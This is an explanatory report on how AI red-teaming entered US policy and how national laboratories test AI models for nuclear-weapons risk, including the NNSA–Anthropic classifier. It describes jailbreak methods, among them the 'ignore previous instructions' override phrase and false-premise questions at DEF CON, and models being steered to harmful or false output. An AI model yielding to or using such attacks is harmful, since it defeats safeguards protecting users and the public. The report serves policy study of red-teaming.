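# Red-teaming of AI systems under law and policy, and the testing of AI for nuclear risk

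## The basic terms of red-teaming, AI testing and nuclear secrecy

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with the consent of its owner or an authority, to find out how it fails. In artificial intelligence, it usually means that testers try to make a model do something its developer meant to prevent, such as reveal private data or help with a weapon. AI companies began red-teaming voluntarily. Since 2023, governments have written the practice into executive orders, laws and bills. In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the ATOMIC Act, under which national laboratories would test the largest models for their potential to cause an "AI nuclear incident".

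Testing AI models for nuclear risk is difficult because most people at the companies that build them have no clearance to see nuclear secrets. The people with clearance work for the government and its laboratories, and they need either the companies' agreement or a law to get access to the models. Officials and researchers also use "red-teaming" for several quite different tests, so a law that requires it may require a great deal or very little.

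### From war games to chatbots

The name "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team played the enemy against a blue team. The US military helped to popularise the method during the Cold War as a way to find weaknesses in a plan before a real adversary did, according to a short history by WTOP (2026), a Washington news station. Red teams still often play the enemy in war games, as the Army War College article *Maximize Your Returns* notes.

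Computer security borrowed the idea of red-teaming. In that field, people with hacking skills try to break into a particular network or site, and those involved largely agree on what the exercise is. The US government defines a red team as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The team's purpose is to show the defenders what a successful attack would do and which of their defences work. Authorisation separates the team from ordinary intruders, and testers who lack it can face legal trouble.

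The meaning of red-teaming is less clear when the term is applied to AI. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a December 2024 workshop to describe a typical exercise. Testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go, to try to make it do that anyway. The workshop participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves acting as an adversary, but some practitioners disagree, saying the term now also covers safety testing with no imagined attacker. The participants also knew of no settled best practice.

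President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined red-teaming broadly, so that structured testing for flaws counted even if nobody played the attacker. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that this turned a specific term into an umbrella term, and that it arguably covered automated scanning and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws), which use different methods.

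### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often identify such models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can calculate it before the model is tested. Computing power is a rough proxy for what the model can do.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers usually combine several. In February 2025, OpenAI published a system card describing how it tested and protected its research tool, *deep research*. The card lists some typical safeguards: filtering sensitive material out of the training data, training the model to apply the company's policies and refuse some requests, and monitoring use after release. Many developers add a classifier, a separate program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning ones. A jailbreak is an input,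 or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what these safeguards are meant to prevent.

A public library, for example, might put a chatbot on its website with a firm rule that it must never reveal what a member has borrowed. The safeguard is that rule, together with any training and filters that enforce it. If a stranger talks the chatbot into listing a neighbour's loans, that is a jailbreak.

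### Four kinds of test

The library could test its chatbot in at least four ways, and policy documents have at times called nearly all of them red-teaming.

The cheapest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The library might write two hundred questions about its catalogue and opening hours, run them automatically and count the correct replies. Anyone can repeat the test on next year's model and compare the scores. OpenAI tested its research tool with a benchmark of 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, most of them related to non-proliferation. But a benchmark covers only what its writers thought to ask, and a model's score may differ from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", ExecutiveGov reported. In its draft guidance of January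 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective.

In a red-team exercise, testers use each reply to choose their next attempt, so they can find failures that nobody had written a question for. The library, for example, hires five people, tells them the rule on loans and gives them a week to break it. The result depends heavily on who the five people are, how long they have and what they look for. As CSET put it, such an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, although officials and companies often treat a clean result as a guarantee.

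An uplift study measures how much more people can achieve with an AI model than with the other tools available, a difference called uplift. For example, the library could ask a hundred students to trace the history of a local street, give a randomly chosen half of them the chatbot and the other half only the ordinary catalogue, and compare the work. Because the assignment is random, the researchers can attribute any difference to the chatbot. Red-teaming often lacks this controlled structure, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

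Paskov and Wei's team interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them, and discussed 16 studies with them. All but one were randomised trials. The median study had 110 participants, the smallest fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000. Six dealt mainly with biology, and the experts did not expect to publish three of the 16, for security or commercial reasons. The interviews also turned up problems that a medical trial seldom has. A company may update the model halfway through, so that early and late participants have in effect taken different drugs. People in the control group may use some other AI tool on the side. And the word "uplift" prejudges the answer, since some studies have found that access to AI did not improve people's performance at all. US guidance on the method is still in draft: NIST opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*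 (2026) for comment on November 24, with a deadline in February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.)

An audit checks claims and procedures. Suppose the library promises to delete all chats after thirty days. An auditor asks for the deletion records and looks for older chats on the server. At an AI company, the auditor might check whether staff ran the tests the company reported, whether they tested the version it released, and whether anyone acted on the results. An auditor need not attack the model. But a company can pass an audit by following a poor procedure exactly.

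### What a model can do and what its safeguards stop

Suppose the library's five testers fail to get a single loan record. The rule may have worked, or the library may never have connected the chatbot to its loan database. In the second case, the chatbot had no records to reveal, so the week of attacks didn't test the safeguard.

The same ambiguity affects tests for dangerous knowledge. Capability tests are meant to show what a model can do without restrictions, and safeguard tests are meant to show whether its protections hold under attack. Researchers call drawing out a model's full abilities "capability elicitation". CSET found that people often use "red-teaming" for both kinds of test. It suggests that people testing safeguards also get an unguarded version of the model for comparison. That requires the developer's cooperation, because outsiders normally have access only to the guarded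 product.

In OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, the company's safety advisory group recommended rating the model "Medium" risk before mitigation, both overall and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a group. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, the company could release a model only if its rating after mitigation was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. A model with a dangerous capability could therefore be released if its safeguards lowered the rating enough, so the release decision relied heavily on tests of those safeguards. Capability tests matter more when a developer lets anyone download the model itself, since users can remove many safeguards.

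### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Everything in the category is secret until the government removes it, whereas most other government secrets become classified only when an official decides that they should be. Section 142 of the Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, requires officials, now at the Department of Energy, to determine from time to time which data they can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The category is separate from the level of secrecy, so a document containing Restricted Data may be Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

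Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The idea dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. All atomic-energy information in the project was secret from the moment it was created. According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some of it, around the end of the war. Congress carried the category into the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954. It is usually read as covering information regardless of who produced it or where. The encyclopedia article *Born secret* adds that the doctrine can make it a crime to discuss what is already public, and that the Department of Energy has called the doctrine controversial.

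The "born classified" doctrine has been tested in court only once, and the case settled little. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *‘Born Classified’*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) wrote that the government's theory required no proof that anyone had classified the information or that it had leaked from the government. Under that theory, the information had only to fit the statutory definition and the publisher to have the knowledge that the Act specifies. A judge blocked the article for some months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

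An AI company's model, trained on public text, might combine scattered facts into a correct statement about weapon design that no official ever wrote down. Read literally, these rules could make that statement Restricted Data. To recognise this, the company would need to know whether the statement is true and whether the government has declassified it. Staff without clearance often cannot find out either. An official cannot simply tell them, because confirming that the statement is correct may itself disclose the secret.

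OpenAI ran into this limit when it tested its research tool. Without using classified information or Restricted Data, the company judged that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons. It also warned that it could not properly assess certain steps in weapons development, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

### The agencies

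Within that department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of the technical knowledge is in the department's national laboratories, which are government research centres run mostly by contractors. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are mainly responsible for weapons research. They have secure computers and staff with security clearances, so they can check a model's answers against classified information.

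The government's general office for testing AI is at NIST, in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 its official name has been the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page describing its duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre should examine, but not nuclear weapons. That is roughly what one would expect of an office that leads unclassified work, though the centre is also supposed to coordinate with the Department of Energy.

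### Bills, statutes, orders and promises

A bill has no legal force unless both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). It then becomes a statute, which binds everyone it covers. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by its end lapse. The present Congress ends in January 2027.

The president uses executive orders to direct federal agencies. An order can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 in its 2023 order to require developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. A later president can cancel an order with a signature, and President Trump cancelled that one in January 2025.

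A more recent order shows the limits. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department then changed the wording of its emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language alone. Compliance has been uneven even inside the government. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

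A voluntary commitment is weaker still. The White House announced one, an accord with AI companies, on the same day as the order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The government cannot compel a company to keep such a promise unless a contract or statute backs it, though a company that breaks one may embarrass itself and could conceivably face a claim that it deceived its customers.

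## How red-teaming moved from company practice into federal policy, 2022 to January 2025

In 2022 a few AI companies red-teamed their language models by their own rules and chose how much to publish about it. By the end of 2023 a presidential executive order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Much of what the order left vague had already been vague in the companies' own exercises. The order was in force for less than fifteen months.

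### Crowd workers at Anthropic

Anthropic documented its early red-teaming in unusual detail. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end of the conversation scored the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A task consisted of five conversations and paid between $7.50 and $9.50 on Mechanical Turk.

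Offering two replies gave the workers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer. It also gave Anthropic training data, in the form of thousands of pairs of replies in which a person had marked one as worse. The company used these pairs to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness, and used those scores to build safer assistants.

As a test, it compared twelve assistants, and the workers did not know which one they were attacking. There were four types, each in three sizes:

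- a plain language model;
- a model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a model that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies steer the training.

The models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The models that discarded their worst drafts were the hardest to attack overall, although Ganguli's team thought they often resisted by being evasive. The prompt alone made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers because their earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that it worked well. Those questions may have been easier to withstand than a person who keeps trying, which would be a reason to use red-teaming.

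The workers made 38,961 attacks, all of which Anthropic published, and rated roughly 35% of them as successes. That figure is hard to interpret because people who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. When three other people re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement among the raters was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

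The coverage was also patchy. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks, and some of them, who were paid by the task, reused one template with different words filled in. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, though the models had been trained on code. Some workers asked for instructions for bombs or drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. The researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations with the relevant expertise. They also listed questions they did not think one company should settle alone, including who should do the red-teaming and what counts as a successful attempt.

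### GPT-4 and the outside experts

OpenAI began recruiting specialists in August 2022 to test GPT-4, the model it released the following March. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, law, education and nuclear risk. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they worked in several rounds on early versions of the model, including one with few safety measures, and OpenAI used what they found to decide what to fix and test next. The company acknowledged that its choice of testers favoured people with advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries.

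The card has little on nuclear topics. Testers looked at whether GPT-4 could supply information needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI reported the main results for all four together. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. This resembles an uplift study, but OpenAI did not report the number of questions or people, or describe any random assignment.

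OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough for anyone to produce such weapons, because making them also requires equipment and materials that are hard to get. The model's answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. According to a footnote, it also repeated many popular misconceptions about radioactivity. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had consulted people who knew about nuclear risk, but it published almost nothing about their conclusions and no separate finding on nuclear weapons.

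In another footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI explained that its testers also did stress testing and boundary testing, which look for unusual cases where a system breaks down, and that it called them all red teamers for simplicity. It was working on clearer terms, partly to avoid giving "false assurances". It took its definition from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could make their claims checkable. The report defines red teaming as a "structured effort" to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in a technology, an organisation or a plan. It says only that this is "often" done by dedicated teams who "seek to adopt an attacker's mindset and methods", so the definition does not require testers to act as attackers.

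### The promises of July 2023

The Biden administration started with voluntary commitments, announcing in July 2023 that seven companies had made them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). The first item in the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming" for misuse, risks to society and national security concerns. The companies would also draw on independent experts, publish their red-teaming procedures, and offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

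The seven companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; what a model could do with tools or physical systems; whether it could copy itself; and social harms such as discrimination. The list omits nuclear weapons, so the companies had not promised to test for nuclear risk, though they were free to do so. OpenAI had already recruited testers with nuclear expertise.

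Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The document contains no measure of "overall more powerful", names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty. The White House called the commitments a first step and acknowledged that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

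Caleb Withers (2023), a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, nonetheless welcomed the emphasis on outside testing, because there was no straightforward way to find out everything dangerous a model could do.

### Two and a half days in Las Vegas

A few weeks later, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a large annual hackers' conference. Anyone who attended could attack models from eight developers. The White House science office helped design the contest. Competitors typed ordinary sentences and did not need to write code (Michigan Public, 2023).

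The organisers reported 2,244 participants, including 220 community college students, in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list all 21, none of which concerned weapons. Contestants could try to extract a hidden credit card number, make the model get a sum wrong, get it to invent a law, or persuade it that an ordinary employee should have administrator rights.

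The contestants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes, of which the organisers accepted 2,702, or about 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their totals.) ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that, among submitted conversations, the success rate was 76% for faulty arithmetic, 61% for invented geography, and only 20% for trying to make a model excuse human rights abuses. Contestants submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won, so these rates overstate how often an attempt works. The accepted entries were about 15% of all conversations.

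The best-known trick, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, failed all 580 times contestants tried it. Asking a question with a false assumption in it worked much better. One contestant asked how the world economy was affected by Qatar being the largest producer of iron, which it is not, and the chatbot described Qatar's rich reserves of ore.

The exercise could not show which developer's model was safest, because the conversations were not labelled with the developers' names and the companies supplied different kinds of systems. Some were research models with little safety training, and others were products with extra layers of protection. The organisers acknowledged this in their report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

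The White House saw the event as evidence that red-teaming could do more than find security holes. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove, an official in its science office, called outside red-teaming an effective way to also find bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Two months later the administration adopted the same broad view in an executive order.

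### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its definition of AI red-teaming requires only "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

The order does not define "structured", but the word suggests a plan, so casually prompting a chatbot would presumably not count. "Flaws and vulnerabilities" covers far more than security. The examples include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, risks of misuse and "limitations". "AI system" is also broad, covering any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. Testers could therefore examine a finished product, with its filters and other safeguards, as well as the model alone.

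The definition adds that red-teaming "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer, and that it is "most often" performed by dedicated red teams that "adopt adversarial methods". A test could lack all of these features and still qualify. The library that checks its chatbot against two hundred prepared questions would arguably be red-teaming, since it has a plan and is looking for flaws.

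The order's wording is very close to the 2020 definition that OpenAI had quoted, though it is unclear whether the drafters took it from there. Both definitions describe a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, mention dedicated teams, and make the adversarial role optional, but the order omits the "attacker's mindset".

### What companies had to report, and when

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model also counted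 if it could easily be modified to perform well at such tasks, and it counted even if the developer had added safeguards.

That is hard to establish before anyone has tested the model, so the order used computing power as an interim trigger. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

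The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. Companies would have to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the trained models, and how those models had performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. Until NIST issued that guidance, companies were to submit the results of any red-team tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

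The section required companies to report test results but did not require them to run the tests. Some press accounts, including one in ITPro Today, incorrectly said that the order required companies to perform red-teaming. In the interim period, a company that had done no testing on those four subjects would have had no results to report. The interim list omitted nuclear weapons, as the July commitments had, even though the definition of the models covered by the reporting duty included them.

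### The Energy Department's task

A different part of the order makes testing AI models for nuclear risk a job for the government. The Energy Department had to draw up a plan within 270 days, by July 26, 2024, for tools and facilities to evaluate AI models, and to carry it out as far as the law and its budget allowed. At a minimum, the department had to develop tools to judge whether a model could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The tools also had to work on the somewhat more capable models expected in the near future, and the department was to develop guardrails to reduce the risks.

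The department had the clearances for the nuclear work, but it would need companies' agreement to get access to their models. The passage directed it to consult private AI laboratories "as appropriate" and did not require any company to submit a model. The department's nuclear security arm, the NNSA, later tested models in classified settings with a company's cooperation.

### The argument over the missing adversary

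Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected in part to making the adversary optional. An official who received a file marked "red-team results" could not then tell from the label whether it described three months of determined attacks or an afternoon of routine checks. Geiger and Chopra also warned that red-teaming, however defined, should not crowd out other safeguards, such as risk assessments and incident response plans.

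They wanted officials to keep different kinds of test separate without ignoring failures outside security. Geiger had been a judge at DEF CON, and both welcomed the order's recognition that people should test AI for discrimination, harmful advice and wrong calculations.

A good reply to the objection is that many AI failures need no adversary. The GPT-4 system card includes an ordinary request that an early version of the model answered with biased assumptions about sexuality and marriage. At DEF CON, the most successful methods were hard to tell from normal use. According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop, "innocent actors may accidentally" steer a model towards the answer they want to hear. A user who believes that Qatar leads the world in iron could do this without intending an attack. If federal policy had counted only simulated attacks as red-teaming, developers could have left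 such failures out of their reports.

The reply is right about what developers ought to test, but it is a weaker reason for calling all of it red-teaming, since the order could have asked for adversarial tests and other tests under separate headings. The distinction matters most for weapons. Someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase the request, lie about its purpose and try again the next day, so a test that includes none of these tactics reveals little about whether the safeguards would stop that person.

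### How loosely people used the term

In early 2024, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to establish what "red-teaming" meant in practice. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, they examined six exercises, including Anthropic's crowd-worker study, the GPT-4 testing and DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, who should do it, what testers should have access to or what anyone should report afterwards.

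The six cases differed widely. Some experts had six or seven months with a model before its release, while crowd workers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. People short of time tended to go for whatever was easiest to break, so the harder risks could go untested. Developers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases, and they did not disclose the full cost in any of them.

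Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises, and no developer withheld its model as a result. A developer can fix a problem and then release the model, but the developers often said so little about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues also pointed out that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest, and that outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block it.

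The team sorted the 104 papers by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 dealt with questions of risk on which reasonable people disagree, such as what counts as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone would call unacceptable, such as leaks of private data. The assumed attacker also varied widely across the papers, from a person who could only type prompts to someone able to tamper with the training data.

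They concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection that does little to protect. They studied only six cases, which they found through public reports, and companies may do more than they disclose. They also acknowledged that in every case red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They proposed a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model they are testing, what threat they have in mind, and who is responsible for fixing what they find.

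Feffer and colleagues read the public comments that NIST had requested on its work under the order. They found that academics, civil society groups and companies, including some with experience of red-teaming, had urged NIST to define red-teaming more clearly.

### NIST's generative AI profile

NIST published its *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to the agency's general framework for managing AI risk. The profile sorts the risks of generative AI into twelve groups, one of which covers information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It suggests actions organisations can take for each group.

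In the profile, NIST called red-teaming an evolving practice and distinguished between teams of ordinary users, teams of experts, mixed teams of both, and teams of people working alongside AI tools. It noted that the quality of the results depends on the testers' background and expertise, and advised organisations to analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. The profile did not set a minimum amount of testing or a standard for passing. NIST also published separate draft guidance that July on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which was still a draft when the order ended.

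CSET's researchers returned to DEF CON in August 2024 and found a second contest that was less flashy and closer to a realistic evaluation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reported some progress, but also unresolved questions among practitioners about how to do red-teaming and what it could achieve.

### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty and the 10²⁶ threshold as a federal trigger. It also ended the Energy Department's presidential mandate to build tests of AI for nuclear and other risks. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under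 Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

Much survived, mostly because it had never been compulsory. NIST's profile remained available as voluntary guidance. The companies' promises of July 2023 predated the order and did not depend on it, though they were no easier to enforce than before. The Energy Department could still test models with willing companies. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could try to use it in the same way.

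The disagreement over what "red-teaming" means also continued. Geiger and Chopra had found the order's definition too broad, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises actual practice as too narrow because testers concentrate on technical weaknesses in models and neglect the wider system. In Congress, some of the 2026 bills include the adversary in their definition, describing red-teaming as "structured adversarial testing".

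## Nuclear red-teaming in classified settings, 2024 to 2025

Under Biden's 2023 order, the Energy Department had until July 2024 to plan its tests of AI models for nuclear and other risks. Its nuclear security arm, the NNSA, began red-teaming one of Anthropic's models in a Top Secret computing environment in April 2024. By August 2025, the agency and the company had built a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Between those dates, Biden issued a national security memorandum that took the job of testing AI for nuclear risks away from the office responsible for most other AI risks. President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026.

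### A separate channel for nuclear risk

The White House (2024) memorandum, issued in October, made the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department the government's main point of contact for developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting on their own, and other risks as appropriate. The Energy Department, rather than the institute, would lead the assessment of nuclear risk.

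Secrecy explains part of this, since an office that does unclassified work cannot use Restricted Data. But it can't be the whole explanation. Biden also wanted classified tests for chemical and biological threats, yet he left the unclassified tests for those threats with the institute, while the Energy Department led both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risk. He gave the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute 210 days to draw up a roadmap for the classified chemical and biological tests.

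A company might therefore deal with two offices about the same model. To coordinate them, Biden required agencies to send their test results to the institute within 30 days, as far as protecting classified information allowed. If any agency found that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer.

### What the NNSA had to build

The NNSA had 120 days, until late February 2025, to "seek to develop" a way of rapidly and systematically testing whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. (A radiological weapon, such as a dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) The work had four main parts:

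- computing infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and classified information about threats;
- automated evaluations, which the agency would update regularly;
- an interface through which people could red-team a model;
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models into these facilities quickly and securely, including companies' private models and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

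Biden's 2023 order had defined red-teaming so loosely that it could cover both automated evaluations and attacks by people. Here they were separate items.

The arrangements for moving models matter because the NNSA cannot send its questions to a company. A well-chosen question can reveal which facts are important, so the model has to be moved to where the questions are kept. The company then has good reason to worry about who might copy its model once it is on somebody else's computers.

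By late April 2025 the department had to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of the NNSA's receiving it at a suitable classification level. It had to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. Testing the modified model gives a better idea of what a determined user could do with a copy. By late July, and at least once a year after that, the department had to report to the president on its findings, whether anything needed correcting and whether its methods were good enough.

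All of this depended on the companies' cooperation, because testing was voluntary and the 30-day period began only once the NNSA had the model. The nuclear provisions gave the department no power to stop a release, and they required a report to the president but not to the public.

They also set no limit on how much help a model could give before officials should object, which is an odd omission in nuclear work. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) points out that Cold War analyses of nuclear systems helped establish accepted levels of risk for safety-critical systems, and that governments have yet to agree on anything comparable for AI. Without such a level, two officials could read the same test result and reasonably disagree about whether it called for action.

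In *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), the Department of Energy welcomed its new role and listed red-teaming as part of the NNSA's job. The announcement also described plans for large facilities to use frontier AI in science and intelligence work. The department would therefore be testing models that it was also eager to use. That is a reason for someone outside the department to see the results, though it need not corrupt the tests.

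### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The NNSA had been working with Anthropic for six months when Biden issued the memorandum. Anthropic disclosed the work that November in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model in a Top Secret cloud environment available through Amazon Web Services. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The two sides later extended the pilot to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and planned to continue until February 2025.

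In a Top Secret environment, a government weapons expert can ask a question that itself reveals sensitive information, then compare the answer with what the government knows. OpenAI could not make that comparison when it tested its research tool.

Anthropic wrote in a technical post in August 2025 that NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude models in this way for a year. The company did not report what the staff found, how many people took part or how many hours they spent. It also did not say whether they had a version of Claude without its usual safeguards, so readers cannot tell whether they were testing Claude's knowledge or its safeguards.

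### From secret findings to a shareable list

After a year of testing, the NNSA had a good idea of what a dangerous conversation with Claude might look like, but it could not tell Anthropic everything it knew. Anthropic, which had many real conversations, had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic described working within these limits as harder than the technical work.

Drawing on its red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with Anthropic's staff, who used the indicators to build a classifier that could sort conversations as they happened. Anthropic compared the classifier to an email spam filter.

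Anthropic described the purpose of the list but not its contents. Presumably the NNSA left out the most sensitive signs. If so, the classifier may miss a question that only a weapons designer would recognise as significant. But including those signs would have made the list useless to staff who weren't allowed to read them.

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to test the classifier, but neither could share the obvious test material. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate both concerning and harmless synthetic prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether each prompt had been labelled correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

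### What the 96% measures

Anthropic announced that the classifier had been 96% accurate in preliminary testing. In the technical post, the company reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless prompts, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

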